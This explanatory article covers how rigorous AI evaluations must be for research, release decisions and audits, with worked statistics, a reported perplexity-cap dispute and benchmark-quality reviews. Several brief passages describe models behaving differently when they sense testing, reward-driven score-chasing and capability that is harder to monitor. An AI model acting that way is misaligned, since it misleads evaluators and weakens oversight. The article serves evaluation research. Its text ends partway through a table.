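# How Rigorous Must an AI Evaluation Be? Research Benchmarks, Release Tests and Audits of Deployed Systems

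## Benchmarks, release tests and audits: what the terms mean

AI evaluation is the study of what an artificial-intelligence system can do, how it tends to behave and how much harm it could cause. Most of it now concerns large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. People can't tell what such a model can do from its design, so they have to test it. Researchers run tests to find out which of two methods works better, companies to decide whether to release a model to the public, and outside inspectors to check systems that people already rely on. The same test is often used for all three purposes. Whether it is good enough for each depends on its rigour, meaning how well its design, execution and reporting rule out wrong conclusions.

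AI evaluation is a young field, and its practices and vocabulary are still unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### Benchmark, evaluation, audit

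A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, a well-known example, consists of grade-school maths word problems. The model gives a short answer, which counts as right only if it matches the answer key exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark like this into a task (the word problems), a metric (exact match) and a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), which is what people care about but cannot measure directly.

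An evaluation is any planned assessment of a model or system, and running a benchmark is one way to do it. In red-teaming, testers attack the system to find out how it fails. In a human uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it with, for example, only a web search. Whatever the method, the tester has to specify the system being tested as carefully as the test itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details to specify, including the model's version, its settings, the tools it can use and the limit on how much text or how many queries it may use. For these purposes, a model that can run its own code is a different test subject from the same model without that tool.

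An audit is a formal assessment of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, by someone independent of those who made them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat it as a formalised process that is usually based on a benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or an uplift study. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a broader process, in which the auditor may also read board minutes and computing logs, interview staff and inspect the company's information security. Part of that work is verification, which means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. A benchmark can be part of an evaluation, which can in turn be part of an audit, but an audit of who can copy the model's files might not need a benchmark.

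Not everyone uses the words this way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise. A footnote adds that others call the single set a benchmark. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* counts a company's internal check as an audit. Even if an internal check is careful and honest, outsiders have only the company's word for it, which is usually what they doubt.

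### One model, three decisions

Suppose a company is building a language model called Wren. Early on, a researcher there wants to know which of two training methods produces the better programmer. She trains a small version of Wren with each and runs both on the same coding benchmark under the same conditions. One solves 61% of the tasks and the other 64%. She and her colleagues, and perhaps other researchers later, use the result to decide which method to pursue. For that, the difference needs to be real. If the benchmark has 500 tasks and the two runs are independent, a gap of three points is only about one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The benchmark can be somewhat too hard, as long as it is too hard for both versions in the same way. If she gets the answer wrong, she loses some weeks and some computing time, and a colleague who repeats the comparison may well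 catch the mistake. The harm is greater when a whole field relies on the same weak benchmark. Bean and colleagues list misdirected research and poorly grounded policy among the consequences.

A year later Wren is finished and the company faces a release decision, which is the choice of whether to make a model available and under what safeguards. The test results now go to executives and safety staff, and sometimes to a government testing body. These readers want to know, for instance, whether Wren would let a novice carry out a cyberattack that he could not manage alone, which they cannot learn from a ranking. They may release the model, release it with filters, restrict it to selected customers or hold it back. If a test misses a dangerous ability and the company releases the model, anyone who signs up can use that ability. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make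 up the trained model, it cannot take them back. A false alarm also does harm, because it keeps a useful product from people who would have benefited.

Six months after Wren's release, an outside auditor examines it. The company has since rewritten Wren's standing instructions, connected it to web search and swapped in an updated version. The auditor checks claims such as "our filters block nearly all requests for malware" and whether staff handle incidents as the company promised in its policy. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators use the report to decide whether to buy, insure, keep relying on the system or demand repairs. If the auditor wrongly clears Wren, they all rely on a safeguard that does not work, and most have no way to notice. If the auditor wrongly faults it, the company loses business it deserved, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a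 structured chance to correct factual errors. They also warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Systems therefore need monitoring, which means repeated or continuous checking after they go into use, and audit findings should expire once their assumptions no longer hold.

The researcher, the executives and the auditor might all run the same coding benchmark on Wren, but each in a different context of use. The context of use is the specific question and decision that a test serves, and it affects even small choices such as how to word a prompt. A tester comparing how two models respond to the same prompt keeps the wording and settings constant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a model's poor results with one prompt are weak evidence of what it could do with a better one, so a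 tester who wants to know the most a model can do adjusts the prompt to suit it.

These uses do not follow a strict order, since audits can take place before release. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models this early, and Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which developers fixed, before launch, safety problems that the institutes had found. Other models never reach the public. A company may keep a powerful model for its own research, where it can still malfunction or be stolen, and an assessor who examines only public products will miss it. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, lighter tests throughout its life and monitoring until its retirement.

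### How a score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A high score is decent evidence of skill at competition problems, but poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

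A test can target the right ability and still contain faults. Internal validity is the degree to which a result reflects the model rather than faults in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. For one problem, the automatic checks look for a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the instructions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the problems and found material defects in 59.4% of them. The share across all 500 is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that one of its models did not solve consistently.

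A test result has external validity if it holds in real use. Wren might answer every one-line question in a customer-service test politely and correctly, then struggle when an angry customer sends six half-sentences and a photograph. Language models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests that they are being tested, a cue that ordinary users don't give.

An evaluation is reproducible if others who repeat it as described get the same result. Language models may give different results even when the "temperature", which controls randomness in the choice of words, is set to zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science attributes some of this variation to the way providers process requests in batches, and warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. A published score is therefore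 hard to check if the provider and settings are not reported. The *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "high scientific and technical rigour" as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The definition does not mention construct validity by name.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing power that testers use to bring out what a model can do. How much they use can greatly change the result. If Wren breaks into a practice computer network on one attempt in five, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both 20% and 67% are accurate, but the larger figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, records five-attempt scoring in tests for chemical, biological, radiological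 and nuclear risks.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. OpenAI found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of one SWE-bench Verified problem, could reproduce details of the problem and its original solution word for word. A good score on that item may reflect memory as much as skill.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, is saturated, with several leading models scoring above 90. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published MMLU score, but cautions that developers may also drop a benchmark for reasons of cost or image.

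In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with an index. They divide the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get R, then compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The method replaces the number of questions with its square root, here 20, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. The standard error is then about 9 points and the index about 0.95, or "very high" saturation. With all 400 questions counted, the standard error falls to about 2 points and the index to about 0.38, or "moderate" saturation. Using the square root, which they prefer, they found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. When they counted every question instead, the benchmarks kept roughly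 the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, so the order deserves more trust than the figure of 29.

The index is also high when the top models have similar low scores. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation" and use "saturation" only when the top scores are both close together and near the ceiling. Saturation isn't always bad, since it can mean that models have mastered the task if the benchmark was valid. A test on which both versions of Wren score 98% won't help the researcher compare them, but her colleague may still find it useful for confirming that last night's update broke nothing.

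### Grading the test and grading the system

A grade attached to an evaluation can describe either the quality of the test or the quality of the system tested. Wren might score 95% on a sloppy benchmark full of leaked questions, or 40% on an excellent one. Both percentages describe Wren, and readers need a separate grade for the benchmark to judge whether to believe them.

People use "audit" for examining tests as well as models. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified examined a test. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model looks for defects in benchmark tasks, with the instruction "You are auditing the benchmark task itself, not any model's performance." The *Safety & Security Chapter* uses separate terms, applying "rigour" to evaluations and using "systemic risk tiers" to describe how much danger a model poses.

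An assurance level states how much confidence an assessment justifies, so it is a measure of the test's quality. Under the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, for example, an auditor could report with very high assurance that Wren's safeguards do not work. A grade for the written report is narrower still. Staufer and colleagues scored evaluation reports on how fully they disclosed their methods and circumstances, and did not judge how well the evaluators had done the work.

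## The argument that each use needs its own standard

A single grade for a benchmark makes sense only if the benchmark is equally good for every use. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have argued about this for decades, and most hold that a test's quality depends on how it is used. If they are right, the same benchmark can be good enough for a researcher comparing two versions of Wren but too weak for the executives deciding whether to release Wren.

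### Validity belongs to a use of a score

The American psychologist Samuel Messick gave this view its best-known form in a 1989 handbook chapter, *Validity*. For Messick, validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they take as a result. A vocabulary test may be good evidence that an applicant knows many English words but poor evidence that she would make a good translator. Messick also named two ways a test can fail as a measure. It may cover too little of the ability, as a coding benchmark does if every task is in Python, or its scores may depend on something other than the ability, such as whether the model puts its answer in the expected format.

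Michael Kane, a later theorist of testing, turned this view into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester writes down every assumption needed to get from the test performance to the decision, then looks for evidence for each. Suppose Wren solves 80% of 1,000 coding tasks and someone concludes that it can safely repair hospital software. That person assumes that the automatic checks marked the answers correctly, that Wren would do about as well on another 1,000 tasks of the same kind, that the skill carries over to real hospital code, and that 80% is good enough for a hospital. The researcher who compares two training methods relies mainly on the first two of these assumptions.

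Some theorists hold that validity belongs to the test itself rather than to each use of it. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On their account, whether to use the test for a given decision is a separate question. A thermometer measures temperature whether a cook or a doctor reads it, but the doctor needs a more precise one. Someone choosing an AI benchmark likewise needs one that suits the decision, so for them the disagreement is mostly about which question to call "validity".

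AI benchmarks offer some evidence that the intended use matters. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions relevant to a described use. It found far fewer questions for programming in Go than for programming in Python, so a company that writes Go may learn very little from a model's good "programming" score. They also found that the models ranked highest on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom when asked to complete a passage instead. Someone choosing a model for a religious-education website would have to decide which format is closer to what its visitors will do.

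Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, also rejects a single standard of rigour, because AI draws on fields with different aims, from mathematics to engineering. Nguyen distinguishes between clear concepts, sound scientific knowledge and reliable performance in practice. A research result can contribute to knowledge without showing that a product is reliable. Systems can also perform well before anyone understands why, and Nguyen thinks modern AI has advanced mostly in this way.

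### Four purposes in Eval Factsheets

Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta (2025) make a more detailed version of the argument in *Eval Factsheets*. They propose 27 questions for documenting any AI evaluation. These cover, among other things, the evaluation's purpose, for which they give four main possibilities.

Engineers run development evaluations while they are building a model. They want fast results and a detailed breakdown of errors, and care less about the absolute score. A selection evaluation helps someone choose between competing models for a particular job, so it needs standard conditions, clear differences between scores and tasks that resemble the job. A deployment evaluation checks whether a system is ready for use, and operators and regulators want it to cover rare failures with serious consequences. Research evaluations are meant to produce general knowledge about what models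 can do. For these, Bordes and colleagues consider construct validity, reproducibility and generalisable results more important than immediate usefulness.

They warn that these priorities often conflict. Wren's engineers might want a test that finishes in ten minutes, so they can run it after every change. A test that fast will probably leave out the long, strange conversations in which a rare failure would appear. If testers add those conversations, the engineers will run the test less often.

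Bordes and colleagues drew up their classification after analysing hundreds of evaluations in several branches of AI. They did not measure how often a test built for one purpose misleads people who use it for another. The classification also has no separate category for repeated checks after release, whose results, unlike those of a single deployment test, must stay comparable from one period to the next.

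### One benchmark of 1,000 items

Some differences between uses are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the low end of the range that Bordes and colleagues call typical, and every item is fair and correctly marked.

The researcher runs two versions of Wren and both score about 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of items each version answers, the standard error of the difference is

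√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With both rates at 0.8 and n at 1,000, this comes to about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points either way, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. The formula assumes that each version answers its own independent random sample from a large pool of possible items. The pool matters because accuracy on these 1,000 items is a different quantity from accuracy on all the items that someone might have written.

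In practice both versions usually answer the same items, which makes the comparison more precise because both tend to get the hard questions wrong. The uncertainty then depends on how often only one version is right. If that happens on 10% of 1,000 items and neither version has a clear lead, the standard error is about √(0.10/1,000), or one percentage point. The margin of error shrinks to about two points, which is small enough for many research decisions.

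The executives have a different question. They send Wren 1,000 requests for working malware, and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high a failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests of the kind tested. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

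The rule also assumes that the trials represent real use and that the graders notice every failure. If the graders notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 0.6%. Attackers are an even bigger problem because they look for wording that works and then share it, so their requests aren't a random sample. Even an unskilled attacker who faces a 0.3% failure rate and makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

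After release, the auditor wants to know whether the failure rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. The usual approximation for the number of cases needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change of this size (the test's power) at 80%. The formula gives about 23,500 cases before the change and another 23,500 after it. It assumes independent cases, a stable rate within each period and the same definition of failure throughout. If earlier data give the old rate precisely, about 9,900 new cases are enough.

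If the failure rate had doubled, an auditor with only 1,000 cases in each period would expect one failure before the change and two after it. The auditor would still have about a 14% chance of seeing no failures after the change, and if the rate had stayed the same, about a 26% chance of seeing two or more.

A popular product produces 23,500 conversations quickly, but a person or an automatic grader has to judge them. If 0.1% of answers are real failures and an automatic grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, it will produce about five false alarms for every real failure. So the auditor needs a very accurate grader as well as a large sample, while the researcher can often manage with a modest sample and an imperfect grader.

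### Public, secret and fresh questions

The strictest sample-size requirement could apply to every use, because a tester who needs 23,500 cases can share them with a researcher who needs only 1,000. This approach doesn't work for openness, because some uses require it and others require secrecy.

Researchers want test questions to be public so that other people can repeat the test, look for wrong answers and argue about whether the questions measure the right thing. Secrecy is more valuable for a release decision because it keeps the questions out of the developer's training data. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous to publish. Bordes and colleagues note that private data guard against contamination but make it harder for others to reproduce results or take part.

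Monitoring adds a conflict between reusing old questions and writing new ones. To see whether Wren has changed since January, the auditor wants to ask it January's questions again. But by June those questions may be in the training data of an updated Wren, and people may be using Wren in ways nobody had thought of in January. New questions avoid both problems, but if the score then falls by four points, the auditor can't tell whether Wren got worse or the questions got harder.

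The history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, shows how a fixed public test becomes less useful over time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9% when MMLU came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU separated models well for several years, which is long enough for a research benchmark. But a regulator who had written "90% on MMLU" into a rule would have been left with a limit close to the highest achievable score, on a test that companies had stopped reporting.

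Testers can combine fixed and fresh items. Educational testing services often put some old questions, known as anchors, into each new exam. If students do as well as before on the anchors but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder. An AI auditor could keep 200 secret anchors and replace the other 800 items each quarter. However, a comparison on only 200 items is imprecise. With success rates near 80%, its margin of error is about 7.8 points under the same independence assumption as before, though using the same items both times should narrow it. The anchors also become less secret each time the auditor sends them to a company's servers.

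Another compromise is to publish questions once they are out of use. Outsiders can then check the quality of last year's test, but they still have to trust the people who hold this year's secret questions. A secret test therefore needs an independent reviewer more than a public one does.

### Goodhart's law

Secrecy matters partly because people change their behaviour once a score has consequences. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

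Part of the effect occurs even if the company is honest. Suppose it trains 100 versions of Wren, all with a true success rate of 80%, and tests each on 1,000 items. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 83% by luck, and the company will choose that version. On a fresh test, its score will probably fall back to about 80%. The more versions the company tries, the larger this overestimate becomes.

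Developers can also raise a score without improving the skill it is meant to measure. For example, they can raise a coding score by training the model on similar puzzles or teaching it to satisfy the automatic checks. These shortcuts are rare when nobody has much to gain, and the score then tracks skill fairly well. Once a bonus or a product launch depends on the score, developers have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest.

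A benchmark's record in research is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work when a rule depends on it. It may have predicted ability for years because nobody had much reason to manipulate it. Yet many safety policies now depend on such results. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, points out that "if-then" commitments, which require a company to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability, rely on accurate evaluations, and it warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

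### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly over whether perplexity, a research measure of how well a model predicts text, could serve as a limit on AI development.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss does not measure what the model learns at this later stage.

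On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which cover 13 models tested on the same unseen data from OpenAI's code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

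Loss has advantages as a measure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, lists Pachocki's reasons: loss sums up broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks, may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) also finds that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

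On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took the idea further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

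Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives these figures:

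| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but capability scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A safety limit depends on the most a model can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss is a guide to the least a model can probably do, but not to the most.

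The capability scores come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval, 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into later training.

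Kaplan's next objection applies Goodhart's law in reverse: a cap would give developers a reason to make their models look worse, whereas a leaderboard rewards them for looking better. They could adjust the end of pretraining, or train with a different objective, so that the loss looks worse but the finished product is just as capable. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so developers would give up almost nothing by doing this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which a developer could surely build but which would be bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, and judge the proposal good but less good than some alternatives.

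A cap might also make training less safe. Companies might apply much heavier reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores in unwanted ways. According to 机器之心, Kaplan reported that among four Claude models that went through later training at the same time, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated alignment tests. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

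Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity depends on the data and on how a developer divides text into tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on their own data, in different units, so a reader can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. This hardly matters to a researcher at OpenAI who tests each new model on the same code, but a limit that applied to every company would need a shared test. Developers could train on the test if it were public, and if it were secret, someone would have to run it on every company's most valuable unreleased models.

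The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that he himself raised the problems of comparing companies and of progress outside pretraining. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies.

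Kaplan's case against a cap on loss alone is convincing, but it is less clear that a cap on the capability index would work. Kaplan argues that a company can lower its index score only by making its product worse or by lying. However, the most worrying models may be ones that a company uses internally and does not sell. The company could get a low score by putting little effort into testing such a model, then use its full capabilities. An evaluator with the same access as an employee would be more likely to notice.

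AI laws already have a similar problem. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for special duties at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used less. Training compute was a reasonable sign of ability when most progress came from larger training runs, but better algorithms have weakened that link, even without anyone trying to avoid the law.

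### What a shared test can still do

Different uses can still share parts of a test. Good items are expensive, particularly when experts have to write them or judge the answers, and a company that pays for them once will want to use them again. Monitoring also requires some continuity between tests. If the release team counted partial malware instructions as a failure and the auditor counts only working code, the auditor can't tell whether Wren's safeguards have improved.

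Statistical methods can also connect different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the index Kaplan used, describes a technique called item response theory, which the index applies to AI. In a common form, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. If a is 1 and a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it should score about 73%. When enough models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, analysts can estimate all these numbers together and place a new model on the scale without running every test. They can also retire a saturated benchmark and keep the scale. The method assumes that one general ability explains most of the scores, so a model that is average overall but unusually good at designing malware could pass unnoticed.

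Most requirements for a good test are also the same for every use. Wrong answer keys, unreported settings and leaked questions are flaws whatever the test is for. Bordes and colleagues use one questionnaire for all four of their purposes, and BenchRisk rates every benchmark against one list of possible failures.

How strictly a test must meet a requirement still depends on the decision. MMLU's error rate of about 6.5% would mean 65 faulty questions in a test of 1,000. A researcher comparing a model that scores 60% with one that scores 75% can probably tolerate that. But if executives are trying to establish that Wren fails less than 0.3% of the time, 65 faulty questions would obscure the three failures they are looking for. Wren's company could sensibly run the same 1,000 public tasks at every stage to catch large changes, as long as the executives add secret tests by people trying to break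 the safeguards and the auditor adds a large, fresh sample from real use.

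## Reviews and interviews that rate benchmark quality

Several research groups have tried to assess how good existing benchmarks are, and for whom. Most score each benchmark against a checklist by reading its paper, website and code rather than running it. Others interview people who build benchmarks or use them at work.

### A checklist for research benchmarks

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) is an early checklist with 46 criteria, based on a literature review and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. It divides a benchmark's life into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. The criteria cover only the first four, because nobody can judge the retirement of a benchmark that is still active. The design criteria include whether the developers defined the ability they wanted to test and consulted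 experts in the subject. For implementation, the reviewer looks for working code, available data and a script that reproduces the published results.

At least two reviewers scored each benchmark. They gave 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues considered a benchmark reasonably good if it averaged 10 or more. Across 24 benchmarks, the averages were 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results. Fourteen neither tested the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty, so readers couldn't tell whether a difference between two models was due to chance.

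MMLU had the lowest overall score, at 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, scored 11.0. AI companies reported results on both when launching new models, without mentioning the difference in quality.

All 46 criteria carry equal weight, so including a contact address adds as much to the score as involving domain experts. Developers could therefore raise their scores by meeting the easy criteria first. Reuel and colleagues accept this because a benchmark with a few easy improvements is still better than one with none. A bigger limitation is that they did not assess construct validity, which they thought would need specialists in each subject. A clearly documented, reproducible benchmark could therefore score well even if it tests the wrong ability.

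Bean and colleagues assessed construct validity directly, with 29 experts reading 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, nearly all from recent years up to 2024. Of these papers, 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, though for some this was only the benchmark authors' view that their design captured what users want. Most papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The experts often read the same paper differently. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

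### BenchRisk and benchmarks for decisions

BetterBench uses a common definition of a benchmark: a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) changes the second half of that definition to "consumed by users to inform their decision making". This makes benchmark developers responsible for more, including their chart's part in the failure when an executive misreads it and releases an unsafe model.

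McGregor and colleagues based their rating system, BenchRisk, on a method from safety engineering. Engineers list the ways an aircraft could fail, estimate how bad and how likely each failure is, and decide what to fix first. To apply this method to benchmarks, McGregor and colleagues went through the documents of 26 benchmarks and collected 57 failure modes (ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real-world decision) and 196 mitigations (steps that make a failure less likely or less harmful).

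They sorted the failure modes into five dimensions. Comprehensiveness is whether the tasks cover everything the benchmark is supposed to cover. Correctness concerns bias in the scores, and consistency concerns how much the scores vary by chance. Intelligibility is whether users understand the results. Longevity is whether the benchmark stays reliable over time, especially once developers train their models to do well on it.

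Each failure mode has a severity *s* between 0 and 1, which the BenchRisk team chose. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case. If a mitigation reduces severity by a fraction *a* and likelihood by a fraction *b*, the benchmark earns

points = s − s(1 − a)(1 − b).

One longevity failure, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and adjust a model until it passes. AILuminate, a product-safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts on-demand testing, which the team judged to cut the likelihood of this failure by 0.7. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language puzzles, doesn't restrict testing and scores 0.

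Each further mitigation acts on the remaining risk. If another mitigation halved the remaining likelihood for AILuminate, the risk would fall from 0.24 to 0.12 and the benchmark would earn another 0.12 points. The team adds up the points in each dimension and rescales the total so that 100 means the benchmark's mitigations have removed all known risk.

Benchmarks can deal with the same failure in different ways. For instance, a developer might build a benchmark's automatic grader into a product and use it to block every answer the grader would fail. The product would then get a perfect score without the model becoming any safer. AILuminate prevents this by keeping its grader secret. WinoGrande marks answers against a fixed list, so it has no grader that a developer could plausibly build into a product. Both benchmarks earn most of the available points.

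### Why a good research benchmark can score badly

These are the BenchRisk scores for seven of the 26 benchmarks. ARC-AGI tests how efficiently a system learns new skills, GSM8K tests grade-school maths, and BBQ tests for social bias.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
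| ARC-AGI-Public | 9 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 63 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 |
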